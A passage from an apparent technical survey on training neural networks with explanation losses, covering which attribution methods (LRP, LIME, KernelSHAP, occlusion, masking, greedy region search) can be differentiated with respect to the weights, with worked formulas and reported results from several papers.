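One LRP map takes about as long as one backward pass. The original ISNet needs a map for every class, because a background cue can also decide the prediction by lowering the scores of the other classes, so its training time grows with the number of classes. The follow-up paper reduces this to one or two maps per image. In one version, relevance starts from all class scores at once. Positive relevance from one class can then cancel negative relevance from another and hide a background cue, so the loss also penalises a second map, made with the positive-only rule, which prevents cancellation. The software condition was also once hard to meet, because LRP needed special code for each type of network, but the same paper includes an implementation that works for any network with ReLU units.

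### Contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition computes the score of a chosen group of features, such as the pixels of one patch, during the forward pass. It splits every activation into a part $\beta$ that comes from the group and a remainder $\gamma$. At the input, $\beta$ holds the group's values and is zero elsewhere. A linear layer multiplies both parts by its weights and divides its bias between them. At a ReLU unit, the new $\beta$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta)$, and the new $\gamma$ is the rest of the unit's output. At the last layer, $\beta$ is the group's attribution score.

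*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) puts this score into an explanation loss. Computing the score involves no backward pass, so training needs only first derivatives. The method also allows the early layers to stay frozen, which saves their share of the backward computation. Rieger and colleagues report that gradient penalties more than double the memory needed for training, while their penalty adds only a small constant amount. The method requires a separate decomposition for each group, so it suits a penalty on a few known regions better than one on a full map of pixels.

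Their main test used photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them and none of the malignant ones did, so a network could use the patch as a shortcut. On test images without patches, ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.87, where AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one. Penalising the patches' contextual decomposition scores raised it to 0.89, and penalising their input gradients lowered it to 0.75. The gradient result is weak evidence against gradients, because memory limits restricted the researchers to batches of 16 images and a low learning rate, and they could not search widely for better settings. Erion and colleagues dispute a claim that contextual decomposition trains much faster than expected gradients. They traced the difference to errors in the other team's implementation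 of expected gradients, and found expected gradients faster in many cases.

### LIME and KernelSHAP as a matrix formula

Papers disagree most openly about whether perturbation-based methods are differentiable. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, wanted to train a predictor of wine quality to rely less on uncertain measurements. They used integrated gradients for the explanation loss and rejected LIME because its linear weights are "model-agnostic and not expressible in θ" and because it would take too much computation. Rao and colleagues also left out LIME and RISE as non-differentiable. Yoshikawa and Iwata (2024), however, train image classifiers through LIME in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*. A short proof shows that they are right to treat LIME as differentiable with respect to the weights.

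LIME divides an image into $D$ regions and makes $M$ masked copies. A row of zeros and ones, $z_m$, records which regions copy $m$ keeps. The model $f_\theta$ scores each masked copy $\tilde{x}_m$, and LIME fits a linear model to the scores by choosing the coefficients $\phi$ that minimise

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} k_m\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_m) - z_m^\top \phi\big)^2 + \epsilon\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2 .$$

The weight $k_m$ is larger for copies that resemble the original, and the last term keeps the coefficients small. Let $Z$ be the matrix with rows $z_m^\top$, $K$ the diagonal matrix of the weights $k_m$, and $\mathbf{f}_\theta$ the vector of the $M$ scores. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $\phi$ is zero:

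$$Z^\top K\,(Z\phi - \mathbf{f}_\theta) + \epsilon\phi = 0 .$$

Solving for $\phi$ gives

$$\phi = H\,\mathbf{f}_\theta, \qquad H = (Z^\top K Z + \epsilon I)^{-1} Z^\top K .$$

Yoshikawa and Iwata used $M = 200$ masks and $D = 64$ regions, so $Z$ is 200 by 64 and $K$ is 200 by 200. The matrix to invert is then 64 by 64, $H$ is 64 by 200, and $\phi$ has one score per region. The formula in their paper has $ZK$ instead of $Z^\top K$. This must be a misprint, because $ZK$ is undefined when $Z$ has 64 columns and $K$ has 200 rows.

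$H$ depends on the masks and their weights, which are the same whatever the model has learned. The weights $\theta$ enter only through the scores $\mathbf{f}_\theta$, so each LIME coefficient is a weighted sum of ordinary model outputs and has the derivative

$$\frac{\partial \phi_i}{\partial \theta_j} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} H_{im}\,\frac{\partial f_\theta(\tilde{x}_m)}{\partial \theta_j}.$$

A small case shows this in numbers. Take the linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with $w_1 = 2$, $w_2 = -1$, $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, and replace masked features with zero. Use three copies with equal weights: one keeps both features, one only the first, and one only the second. With $\epsilon = 0$, the formula gives

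$$\phi_1 = \tfrac13\big(f_{\text{both}} + 2f_{\text{first}} - f_{\text{second}}\big) = \tfrac13(5 + 12 + 1) = 6 .$$

The coefficients 1/3, 2/3 and −1/3 are the same for any model, including a deep network. Here, the derivative of $\phi_1$ with respect to $w_1$ is $\tfrac13(3 + 6 - 0) = 3$, so a penalty on $\phi_1^2$ has the derivative $2 \cdot 6 \cdot 3 = 36$, and a training step lowers $w_1$.

Wang and colleagues therefore base their argument on a misunderstanding of "model-agnostic". LIME doesn't need access to a model's internals, but the outputs it uses still depend on the model's weights. The LIME objective in their own paper is a weighted least-squares problem of the same form, with measured feature values in place of zeros and ones. The one exception is that some versions of LIME first select a handful of features and then fit the linear model to those alone. The selection changes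 only in jumps, although the coefficients of the selected features still have derivatives.

KernelSHAP uses the same formula with different weights. A mask that keeps $s$ of the $D$ regions gets the weight

$$k = \frac{D-1}{\binom{D}{s}\,s\,(D-s)},$$

which makes the coefficients approximate Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total fairly among contributors. The weight is infinite for the full image and for the fully masked one. Implementations handle this by forcing the coefficients to add up to the difference between those two scores, and the solution is still linear in the model's outputs.

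Occlusion and RISE also have the form $\phi = H\,\mathbf{f}_\theta$. An occlusion score is the difference between two model outputs, so each row of $H$ contains one 1, one −1 and otherwise zeros. RISE averages random masks, weighting each by the model's score for the image it leaves visible:

$$\phi = \frac{1}{Mp}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_\theta(\tilde{x}_m)\,z_m ,$$

where $p$ is the probability that a mask keeps a given region. Here $H = Z^\top/(Mp)$.

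### First derivatives, but many of them

None of these four methods needs a second derivative. For Grad-CAM, by contrast, the product rule gives, before the final ReLU,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_j}\sum_c \alpha_c A_{cp} = \sum_c\left(\alpha_c\frac{\partial A_{cp}}{\partial\theta_j} + A_{cp}\frac{\partial \alpha_c}{\partial\theta_j}\right),$$

and the last factor is a derivative of a derivative. Yoshikawa and Iwata draw the same contrast in their diagram of the two computations. Perturbation-based methods thus avoid the difficulty that ReLU networks pose for gradient penalties. The biases receive an ordinary training signal, and the model's outputs change continuously when a unit switches on or off.

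If $D$ is the explanation loss, backpropagation through a mask-based explanation first computes one number per masked copy, $c_m = \sum_i H_{im}\,\partial D/\partial\phi_i$, and then the sum of $c_m\,\partial f_\theta(\tilde{x}_m)/\partial\theta$ over the copies. This is ordinary training on $M$ masked images, each with its own positive or negative weight. With 200 masks, a step takes roughly 200 times the computation of ordinary training on the same image, compared with two to three times for an input-gradient penalty. Fitting the linear model adds little computation, since inverting a 64 by 64 matrix takes a few hundred thousand operations, and $H$ has to be computed only once if every image uses the same masks.

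The software doesn't need to hold the computations for all the masked copies in memory at once. It can first score every copy without recording anything for differentiation, compute the numbers $c_m$, and then run the copies again in small groups, adding up their derivatives. The result is exact and requires one extra forward pass per copy.

The objection in *Show or Suppress?* about the amount of computation is therefore sound for large networks and many regions, but not for every problem. The wine model had five inputs and three layers. Five features allow only 32 masks, so even a complete set would have been feasible. Occlusion takes even less computation if the loss concerns a single known region, because it needs only two runs of the model.

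### Masks and regions found by search

Some perturbation-based methods look for the best mask instead of averaging over many. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, give a general formula for them:

$$m^* = \arg\min_m\; \lambda_{\text{out}}L_{\text{out}}\big(f(x\odot(1-m))\big) + \lambda_{\text{in}}L_{\text{in}}\big(f(x\odot m)\big) + R(m).$$

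The mask $m$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term rewards a mask whose removal destroys the evidence for the class, the second rewards a mask whose contents suffice for the prediction, and $R$ favours small, smooth masks. The best mask depends on the weights, but no formula expresses it directly. If $J$ is the whole expression and the minimum is smooth and isolated, calculus still gives a derivative:

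$$\frac{d m^*}{d\theta} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial m^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial m\,\partial\theta}.$$

For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the matrix in brackets has 50,176 rows. One can instead differentiate through every step of the search, but this takes a lot of memory. Both methods give a zero gradient for pixels whose mask value stays at 0 or 1 when the weights change slightly.

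An alternative that takes less compute is to train a second network to produce the mask in one pass. Phang and colleagues studied a version that takes the classifier's inner activations as input, so its masks have a first derivative with respect to the classifier's weights. But as the classifier changes, the masking network becomes outdated and needs further training. Phang and colleagues got better masks on several measures by training the masking network against a pool of changing classifiers, but these masks show what any classifier might use and may not explain a particular one.

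Greedy search is the hardest method to differentiate. It tries every region, keeps the one whose removal lowers the score most, and repeats until it has a short list. A small change in the weights nearly always leaves the list unchanged, so the derivative is zero. The list can still serve as a target. Alternatively, training can hold the chosen regions fixed and differentiate the model's score on them. This changes how much the model relies on those regions but ignores that the list itself depends on the model.

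### What "non-differentiable" means

Authors who call a method non-differentiable may mean only that it does not compute derivatives. LRP, LIME and occlusion do not compute derivatives, but this does not prevent training on their explanations.

Rankings, top-k choices, thresholds and greedy search are non-differentiable in a stronger sense, because their results change only in jumps. Smooth approximations often help. Yoshikawa and Iwata needed one for a loss that keeps the $s$ highest-scoring pixels and replaces the rest. They instead kept a share $\sigma(T(\phi_i - t_s))$ of each pixel, where $\phi_i$ is the pixel's score, $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, $t_s$ lies halfway between the $s$-th and the next highest score, and $T$ sets how sharp the transition is. For four pixels with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, $s = 2$ and $T = 1$, the exact choice would keep shares of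 1, 1, 0 and 0. The smooth version keeps 0.82, 0.62, 0.38 and 0.18, and these shares change smoothly with the scores. Only the loss needed this approximation, since the LIME map was already differentiable. Similarly, Rao and colleagues could not train on a common measure of overlap between a map and a human annotation, because it first turns the map into a yes-or-no mask. They trained on the share of positive attribution that falls inside the annotated boxes instead.

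Some attribution methods are differentiable with respect to the weights, but their available code doesn't support it. Rao and colleagues wanted to train on the built-in explanations of B-cos networks, which compute their output as $W(x)\,x$, a linear function whose coefficients depend on the input. The attribution map $W(x) \odot x$ is differentiable, but the published code treated $W(x)$ as a constant, so they had to write a new version. Widely used packages for LIME and KernelSHAP have the same problem because they take the model's outputs as plain numbers, with no record of how the weights produced them.

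Finally, the weights may be unavailable, for example when a company offers its model only through an online service. Nobody outside the company can then differentiate that model's attribution maps with respect to its weights, even if the derivatives exist. Whoever trains a model has its weights, so this restriction affects only models that supply targets.

The table shows which attribution methods can be differentiated with respect to the weights when the neural network's outputs are differentiable. "First" and "second" refer to the order of the derivatives that training requires.

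| Method | Depends on the weights | Usable derivative | Software | Cost per example | Use as the model's own map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Yes | Second | Standard | One double backpropagation | Yes |
| Gradient times input | Yes, unless the input value is zero | Second | Standard | One double backpropagation | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | Yes | Second | Standard | One per noisy copy | Yes, with few copies |
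| Integrated gradients | Yes | Second | Standard | 20 to 300 gradients | Expensive, except in special networks |
| Expected gradients | Yes | Second | Standard | One gradient can suffice | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | Yes | Second; zero where the final ReLU cuts off | Standard | Backward pass to an inner layer | Yes |
| Attention, attention rollout | Only on weights before the last attention matrix | First | Fast code may not store the matrices | Very low | Yes, but not specific to a class |
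| LRP, Excitation Backprop | Yes | Yes, through the relevance pass | Special code | About one backward pass per map | Yes |
| Contextual decomposition | Yes | First | Special code | One decomposition per group | Yes, for few groups |
| Occlusion | Yes | First | Standard | One run per region, plus one | Yes, for few regions |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | Yes | First | Easy to write, but common packages block it | One run per mask, often hundreds | Yes, if affordable |
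| RISE | Yes | First | Easy to write | Often thousands of runs | Rarely affordable |
| Masks found by optimisation | Yes | Only where the best mask shifts smoothly | Special code | A whole search, then its derivative | Rarely practical |
| Regions found by greedy search | Yes | Zero almost everywhere | No remedy in code alone | Many runs | No, only as a target |
| Any method, weights out of reach | Yes | May exist | Nobody outside can compute it | Depends on the method | No, only as a target |

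### How differentiable methods compare as guides

An attribution method with a usable derivative may still be a poor training target. Rao and colleagues compared several attribution methods for guiding models on PASCAL VOC and COCO, whose everyday photographs can each show several kinds of object. The explanation loss rewarded a high share of positive attribution inside boxes that people had drawn around the objects. The table gives the best share on PASCAL VOC for three variants of ResNet-50 when the loss acted on pixel-level maps, along with the F1 score for recognising the objects.

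| Guided map and network | Attribution inside the boxes | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, ordinary network | 55.8% | 69.0% |
| Integrated gradients, X-DNN | 62.3% | 68.9% |
| Built-in explanation, B-cos network | 71.7% | 79.4% |

The B-cos maps score much higher than the others, but each method ran on its own type of network, so the figures compare pairs of method and network. The B-cos maps also had the highest share before any guidance. The differences were smaller when the loss was applied to maps of the last convolutional layer, where guidance worked well for all three networks. Grad-CAM gave nearly the same results as the other methods at that layer, as expected from the formulas, because in these networks it differs from gradient times input mainly in its final ReLU. Guiding at an intermediate layer also sped up training, by up to a factor of two for the B-cos network,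 with similar gains in the pixel-level maps.

A model's map can lie inside the boxes even if the model uses the wrong evidence. Accuracy on a dataset called Waterbirds-100 is a better test of which evidence the model uses. All the training photographs in this dataset show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so a network can learn the background instead of the bird. The table gives accuracy on waterbirds on land, averaged over four runs for the guided networks and two for the unguided ones. Only 1% of the training images had boxes.

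| Guided map and network | No guidance | Pixel-level guidance | Last-layer guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, ordinary network | 53.7% | 47.9% | 60.7% |
| Integrated gradients, X-DNN | 38.6% | 49.2% | 54.2% |
| Built-in explanation, B-cos network | 43.4% | 56.1% | 53.1% |

The ordinary network had the worst pixel-level maps in the first comparison, but here it reached the highest accuracy when the loss acted on its last layer. Pixel-level guidance made the same network less accurate on these birds. Accuracy varied by several percentage points between runs, so the small gaps mean little, but changing the layer while keeping the same attribution formula changed the ordinary network's accuracy by almost 13 points.

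## How have perturbation and masking methods been used in training?

Perturbation-based methods have usable derivatives, but one map can take hundreds of model runs, and training requires maps for thousands of inputs. Some researchers use few enough runs to differentiate through all of them. Others search for the important regions without derivatives and differentiate only a few scores at the end. Still others leave the explanation out of the loss and use it to make new training examples or labels.

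### Differentiating through the masked outputs

Occlusion takes little computation when the loss concerns only a few known words. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, used it on BERT, an early transformer language model that they had fine-tuned to detect hate speech. The model treated words such as "Muslim", "gay" and "black" as signs of hate in themselves, whatever the rest of the sentence said. Kennedy and colleagues collected 25 such group words. If $s(x)$ is the model's score for "hate" minus its score for "not hate", the occlusion score of a word $w$ is

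$$\phi(w) = s(x) - s(x \setminus w),$$

where $x \setminus w$ is the text with a padding symbol in place of $w$. The explanation loss is $\alpha \sum_w \phi(w)^2$ over the group words in the text.

They also tried sampling and occlusion (SOC), in which a second language model repeatedly replaces the words around $w$, and $\phi(w)$ is the average change in score over these altered contexts.

The training data were 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. The table gives the F1 score on held-out posts and the accuracy on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contain the group words. The researchers assumed that none of the articles was hateful, so every error on them counts as a false alarm. The BERT figures are averages over ten runs.

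| Training of BERT | F1 on Gab posts | Accuracy on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 77.8% |
| Group words deleted from all texts | 63.4% | 89.8% |
| Occlusion penalty, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 64.1% | 89.4% |
| SOC penalty, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 69.5% | 83.2% |
| SOC penalty, $\alpha = 1$ | 66.7% | 90.1% |

Plain occlusion did about as well as deleting the words, as expected, because if $\phi(w)$ is zero in a post, the model gives that post the same score with and without the word. SOC is less strict because it squares an average over contexts, so a group word can still raise the score in some contexts and lower it in others if these effects cancel out. With the stronger SOC penalty, false alarms fell from 22% to 10% of the articles, and F1 fell by only about one point. F1 varied by one to three points between runs, so the weaker penalty's apparent gain over ordinary training may be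 due to chance.

Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, pursued a different goal. They did not try to change which features a model uses. They wanted a model that LIME can describe accurately. For each training input $x$, their method, ExpO, samples $m$ nearby points $x'_j$, runs the model on them, and fits a linear model with coefficients $\beta$ to the outputs. The penalty is the remaining error:

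$$\min_\beta\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(f_\theta(x'_j) - \beta^\top x'_j\big)^2 .$$

The penalty is zero for any linear function, so nobody has to specify which features should matter. Plumb and colleagues differentiate through the fit, but treating $\beta$ as a constant would give the same gradient. The coefficients already minimise the penalty, so a tiny change in them leaves it unchanged to first order. A penalty on the coefficients themselves would need the derivative of the fit.

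The method needs more sampled points than features, because otherwise a linear model can fit every point exactly and the penalty becomes zero. This requirement was easy to meet in the experiments, where most tables had between 7 and 102 columns. Each model trained in a few minutes on an ordinary processor. A faster variant changes one randomly chosen feature at a time.

On seven regression datasets, the penalty reduced the error of LIME's linear approximation by at least about 25% and often by more than half. On red wine data, the error fell from 0.033 to 0.0025. Predictions stayed about as accurate or improved slightly. In a user study, participants tried to raise a model's predicted house price to a target by changing one feature at a time, with an explanation to guide each change. The 54 participants included in the analysis needed 8.0 changes on average with the ExpO model and 11.5 with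 an ordinary one. The explanation method stayed the same throughout, so the explanations became more faithful because the model had changed.

Yoshikawa and Iwata also make models easier to explain, but they judge a map by two masking tests. The insertion score starts from a blank image, restores the pixels in order of their attribution scores, and averages the probability of the class along the way. The deletion score removes the pixels in the same order. A faithful map should have a high insertion score and a low deletion score. Their loss contains a smooth version of each:

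$$-\frac{\lambda_1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log f_\theta(x^{\text{ins}}_s) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_2}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log\frac{f_\theta(x^{\text{del}}_s)}{f_\theta(x)} .$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the probability of the correct class. The image $x^{\text{ins}}_s$ shows mainly the $s$ highest-scoring pixels, and $x^{\text{del}}_s$ shows mainly the others. With LIME, each training step runs the model on the masked copies to score the regions, then runs it again on the images masked according to those scores. Backpropagation passes through both sets of runs.

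The loss uses the sigmoid shares from the four-pixel example to select the top $s$ pixels. Yoshikawa and Iwata set the sharpness $T$ separately for each image, as the inverse of the average gap between neighbouring scores. If $T$ were much larger, nearly all shares would be close to 0 or 1, and their derivatives would be almost zero. A small penalty on the squared attribution scores keeps them from growing indefinitely. *Differentiable Top-k Operator with Optimal Transport* (2020) derives another smooth substitute for top-$k$ selection from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving mass as efficiently as possible.

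They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 they had already trained. Using LIME in the loss gave better insertion and deletion scores than ordinary fine-tuning or image versions of ExpO. They reported per-image changes only for Grad-CAM, which can replace LIME in the loss. Both scores improved for 57.8% of 1,000 test images, compared with 34.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 38.7% with the ExpO fidelity penalty. Both worsened for 6.9% of the images, compared with 11.1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

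Because the method trains on two scores, it should be expected to improve them. Merely learning to recognise partly hidden objects would not explain the improvement in both, because it would also raise the class probability in the deletion test and so make the deletion score worse. The method also improved a measure that was not in the loss, the correlation between the attribution scores of randomly removed regions and the resulting drop in the model's output.

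All these methods explain a network from outside. Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021), in *Shapley Explanation Networks*, instead build networks from small modules that compute Shapley values as part of every prediction. A module with two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ and baseline values $r_1$ and $r_2$ gives the first input the score

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[f(x_1,x_2)-f(r_1,x_2)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x_1,r_2)-f(r_1,r_2)\big].$$

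Computing Shapley values for a module with two inputs takes four runs of a small function. The number of runs doubles with each additional input, so modules usually have two to four inputs, and the network combines many overlapping modules. In a network with one layer of modules, the scores are exact Shapley values. In deeper networks, they still add up to the output but need not be exact. The forward pass computes the scores, so training with a penalty on them requires only ordinary backpropagation, but the method works only for networks built from these modules.

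### SHAP penalties for tree models

Many models of tabular data consist of decision trees, which have no weights that gradient descent could adjust. LightGBM, a popular program for training such models, adds one tree at a time. It fits each new tree to correct the current predictions, using the derivative of the loss with respect to those predictions. A penalty on SHAP values would therefore also need a derivative with respect to each prediction.

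*SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models* (Saadallah, 2025) adds two SHAP penalties to LightGBM's loss but does not give their derivatives. The published procedure computes the total loss after each new tree and then updates the model to reduce it, but the paper does not explain how the SHAP terms affect the update. Cross-validation, which compares settings on held-out data, selects the penalty weights.

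One penalty favours predictions that depend on few features. The other is meant to give similar inputs similar explanations, but its formula compares all pairs of inputs, including dissimilar ones. SHAP values add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, so this second penalty reaches zero only if the model makes the same prediction for every input.

The reported gains are small. Across five classification datasets, the F1 score rose from 0.914 to 0.921, and the entropy of the SHAP values, which is lower when few features dominate, fell from 1.83 to 1.65. The stability of the explanations did not improve. Saadallah calls the work a first exploration. Because the paper gives neither a derivative nor a description of the update, it is weak evidence that SHAP penalties can guide how trees are grown.

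### Searching without gradients, then differentiating the chosen regions

The list of regions that a greedy search produces has no useful derivative, but the model's output on those regions has one. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, base a training method on this difference. They divide each image into 50 regions and judge a set of regions $S$ by

$$F_\theta(S) = p_\theta(y \mid x_S) + 1 - p_\theta(y \mid x_{\setminus S}),$$

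where $p_\theta(y \mid x_S)$ is the probability of the correct class when only $S$ is visible, and $p_\theta(y \mid x_{\setminus S})$ is its probability when $S$ is hidden. $F_\theta$ is high if the regions suffice for the prediction and the model cannot do without them. A human mask or box marks the object. The training procedure runs as follows.

1. Compute the ordinary task loss for a batch of images. In nine steps out of ten, update the weights with this loss alone.
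2. In every tenth step, select the images that the model classifies correctly with a probability above 0.75.
3. For each selected image, search greedily for the regions that raise $F_\theta$ most. Stop after ten regions, or earlier if the chosen regions alone give the correct class a probability above 0.8.
4. Treat the resulting list as a constant, along with the decision to stop and the decisions about which regions lie outside the object.
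5. If the first region $v_1$ lies outside the object, add $F_\theta(\{v_1\})$ to the loss. Chen and colleagues call this the deviation loss.
6. For each later region outside the object, add $\max\big(0,\; F_\theta(S_r) - \mathrm{sg}[F_\theta(S_{r-1})]\big)$, where $S_r$ contains the first $r$ regions and sg is a stop-gradient. This is the redundancy loss.
7. Add half of each of these two losses to the task loss and update the weights.

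Suppose the first region in a photograph of a dog is a patch of grass. If the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.5 when only the grass is visible and 0.7 when the grass is hidden, then $F_\theta = 0.5 + 1 - 0.7 = 0.8$. Training can reduce this penalty by lowering the first probability and raising the second, which makes the model rely less on the grass to predict "dog".

The stop-gradient in the redundancy loss keeps training from shrinking the difference by raising $F_\theta(S_{r-1})$, which would make the earlier regions more decisive even if they also lay outside the object. But it leaves only the derivative of $F_\theta(S_r)$, so the update reduces the influence of the whole set, including any regions on the dog. The update also doesn't account for the size of the gain, so a region that adds 0.01 to the score produces the same kind of update as one that adds 0.5.

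Most of the computation doesn't use derivatives. A plain greedy search for ten of 50 regions compares up to 455 sets and runs the model twice for each. Training then differentiates through at most 20 runs. Chen and colleagues also mention faster variants of the search.

They compared the method with losses on gradient-based maps and with two controls that use the same human masks but no attribution map. One control sometimes replaces the background of a training image with a uniform colour, and the other puts the object on a background from a different image. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, on two photo datasets, Saliency-Bench and ImageNet-S. CLIP is an image model trained with captions, and ViT is a vision transformer.

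| Training | Saliency-Bench, CLIP | Saliency-Bench, ViT | Saliency-Bench, ResNet-101 | ImageNet-S, CLIP | ImageNet-S, ViT | ImageNet-S, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 61.6 | 53.8 | 41.2 | 79.1 | 79.1 | 70.3 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 62.5 | 53.6 | 55.7 | 79.6 | 79.2 | 71.0 |
| Grad-CAM-type map matched to the mask | 61.8 | 53.1 | 55.3 | 79.3 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| Background made uniform | 64.4 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 80.1 | 76.9 | 70.8 |
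| Background exchanged | 64.8 | 58.8 | 55.9 | 80.6 | 74.9 | 69.1 |
| Region search | 65.4 | 58.1 | 55.9 | 79.8 | 79.4 | 73.1 |

The region search's largest gain over plain fine-tuning is almost 15 points, for ResNet-101 on Saliency-Bench. The input-gradient penalty comes within 0.2 points of that result, a gap far smaller than the variation between runs. On the same benchmark, the region search leads the gradient penalty more clearly, by 2.9 points with CLIP and 4.5 points with ViT.

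The controls show how much of this comes from the masks themselves. In three of the six columns, a control that only edits the background does better than the region search. The search is ahead in the other three, by 0.7 points with CLIP on Saliency-Bench and by about 2.4 points with ViT and ResNet-101 on ImageNet-S. It averages 68.6% over all six columns, against 67.6% for the better control. This advantage is modest, and the search requires hundreds of additional runs per selected image.

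In a test without the redundancy loss, the deviation loss seemed to account for most of the gain in two of the three models. On Saliency-Bench, the deviation loss alone raised ResNet-101 from 40.6% to 55.4%, and the redundancy loss added another half a point. But for ViT, the redundancy loss added 3.3 points, more than the deviation loss did.

Chen and colleagues also applied the method to a language model that operates a phone by choosing where to tap on the screen. The human target was a box around the correct button. Taps succeeded in 84.6% of cases after ordinary fine-tuning, 86.2% after training with the screen blurred or masked outside the box, 87.7% after reinforcement learning, and 89.2% after training with the region search. Each figure comes from a single training run. All four are multiples of 1/65, so the test may have had as few as 65 tasks, in which case each method made only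 one more successful tap than the one before it.

### Turning corrections into training examples

A person's knowledge that part of an input is irrelevant can also be put into the training data. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) does this with a procedure called CAIPI. The program picks an unlabelled input, predicts its class, and shows a person the prediction with a LIME explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the person marks that part.

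For each part of the input that a person marks, CAIPI makes one or more copies of the input with a random or different value for that part and keeps the same label. It then adds these counterexamples to the training data and retrains the model. CAIPI uses LIME only to help the person find the error. Because training doesn't differentiate the explanation, the procedure works with any model and any attribution method.

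In a linear model, counterexamples have the same effect as a gradient penalty. Let $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, suppose $x_2$ is irrelevant, and add random noise $\xi$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ to $x_2$ in the copies. The expected squared error on a copy with the target value $y$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) + w_2\xi - y)^2\big] = (f(x)-y)^2 + \sigma^2 w_2^2 .$$

The second term penalizes the squared input gradient of $x_2$. In a deep network, the two methods are no longer the same, because a counterexample can change a feature a lot, while the gradient describes only tiny changes.

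Teso and Kersting tested counterexamples on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, with the same misleading corner squares that Ross and colleagues had added to digits. Without corrections, a small network classified 48% of the test images correctly. One counterexample per training image raised this to 82%. The input-gradient penalty reached 85%, and five counterexamples per image exceeded that. Using five makes the training set six times as large but requires no second derivatives. The researchers knew where the squares were and randomised them directly, so the experiment doesn't test whether LIME can find the problem.

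The effect of corrections also depends on the model. In another test, two rules each explained all the labels, and the corrections supported one of them. A linear classifier that spreads its weight over many features hardly responded, while a similar classifier biased towards using few features moved clearly towards the supported rule.

Training on foreground-only images keeps the object that a person has outlined, replaces everything else with a constant colour, and uses the usual label. The two background controls of Chen and colleagues are related but milder methods, as are the mask-based edits that Dembinsky and colleagues found more effective than penalties on attribution maps.

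### Masking inside the network

A mask can also act on a network's inner features. Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, add a small gate to the last feature map of an image classifier. If $H_u$ is the vector of features at position $u$, the gate computes

$$M_u = \sigma(v^\top H_u + b),$$

a number between 0 and 1, from learned weights $v$ and $b$. The classifier then uses the average of $M_u H_u$ instead of the average of $H_u$. An additional loss trains the gate to be open inside a human-drawn box and closed outside it. This loss requires only first derivatives, and no attribution map appears in it. The researchers compute Grad-CAM only afterwards, from the features before the gate.

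The model was a ResNet-50 trained on CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs. The localisation score in the table ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how well a box drawn around the strongest part of the Grad-CAM map matches the true box.

| Training | Localisation score |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.584 |
| Gate trained, rest of the feature network frozen | 0.597 |
| Gate trained on boxes from other images | 0.619 |
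| Gate trained, but the classifier bypasses it | 0.683 |
| Gate trained and used by the classifier | 0.715 |
| Same type of loss applied directly to an activation map | 0.769 |

Supervising the map directly gave the best localisation but lowered accuracy from 74.9% to 73.7%, whereas the gate kept accuracy at 74.8%. On photographs of dogs, the gate raised the localisation score from 0.757 to 0.832 with almost no loss of accuracy. Leaving the map out of the loss therefore sacrifices some localisation to preserve accuracy. It also means that the test no longer uses the quantity that training optimised.

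Most of the improvement comes from the box loss changing the features that the gate and the classifier share, not from the masking. About three quarters of the gain remained when the classifier ignored the gate, and almost all of it disappeared when the shared features were frozen.

This may not hold for other kinds of network. Grad-CAM differentiates the class score through the gate, so the gate could change the map without changing the underlying features. Liang and colleagues tested for this by treating the gate as a constant when they computed the map. The ResNet-50 score fell only from 0.715 to 0.712, but the apparent gain in a Swin Transformer disappeared.

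### Teaching a language model to report what it used

A perturbation test can also label sentences that a language model is trained to write. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) study questions that include a user's suggested answer. If the model gives that answer, it may have followed the suggestion or already known the answer. Their method, CREDIT, trains the model to state which happened.

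To obtain the labels, they remove the suggestion and ask the same question four more times. If the model did not originally give the suggested answer, they label the suggestion as not influential. If it did, they label the suggestion as influential when the model gives that answer at most once without it, and as not influential when the model gives that answer at least three times. They discard cases where the model gives it exactly twice. This is occlusion applied to one part of a prompt, with the yes-or-no result used as a training target.

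Zhou and colleagues then replace only the last line of the model's original response. The new line names the suggestion if it was influential and otherwise states that the answer relied on nothing. They use ordinary fine-tuning to train the model on the edited responses, without human labeling.

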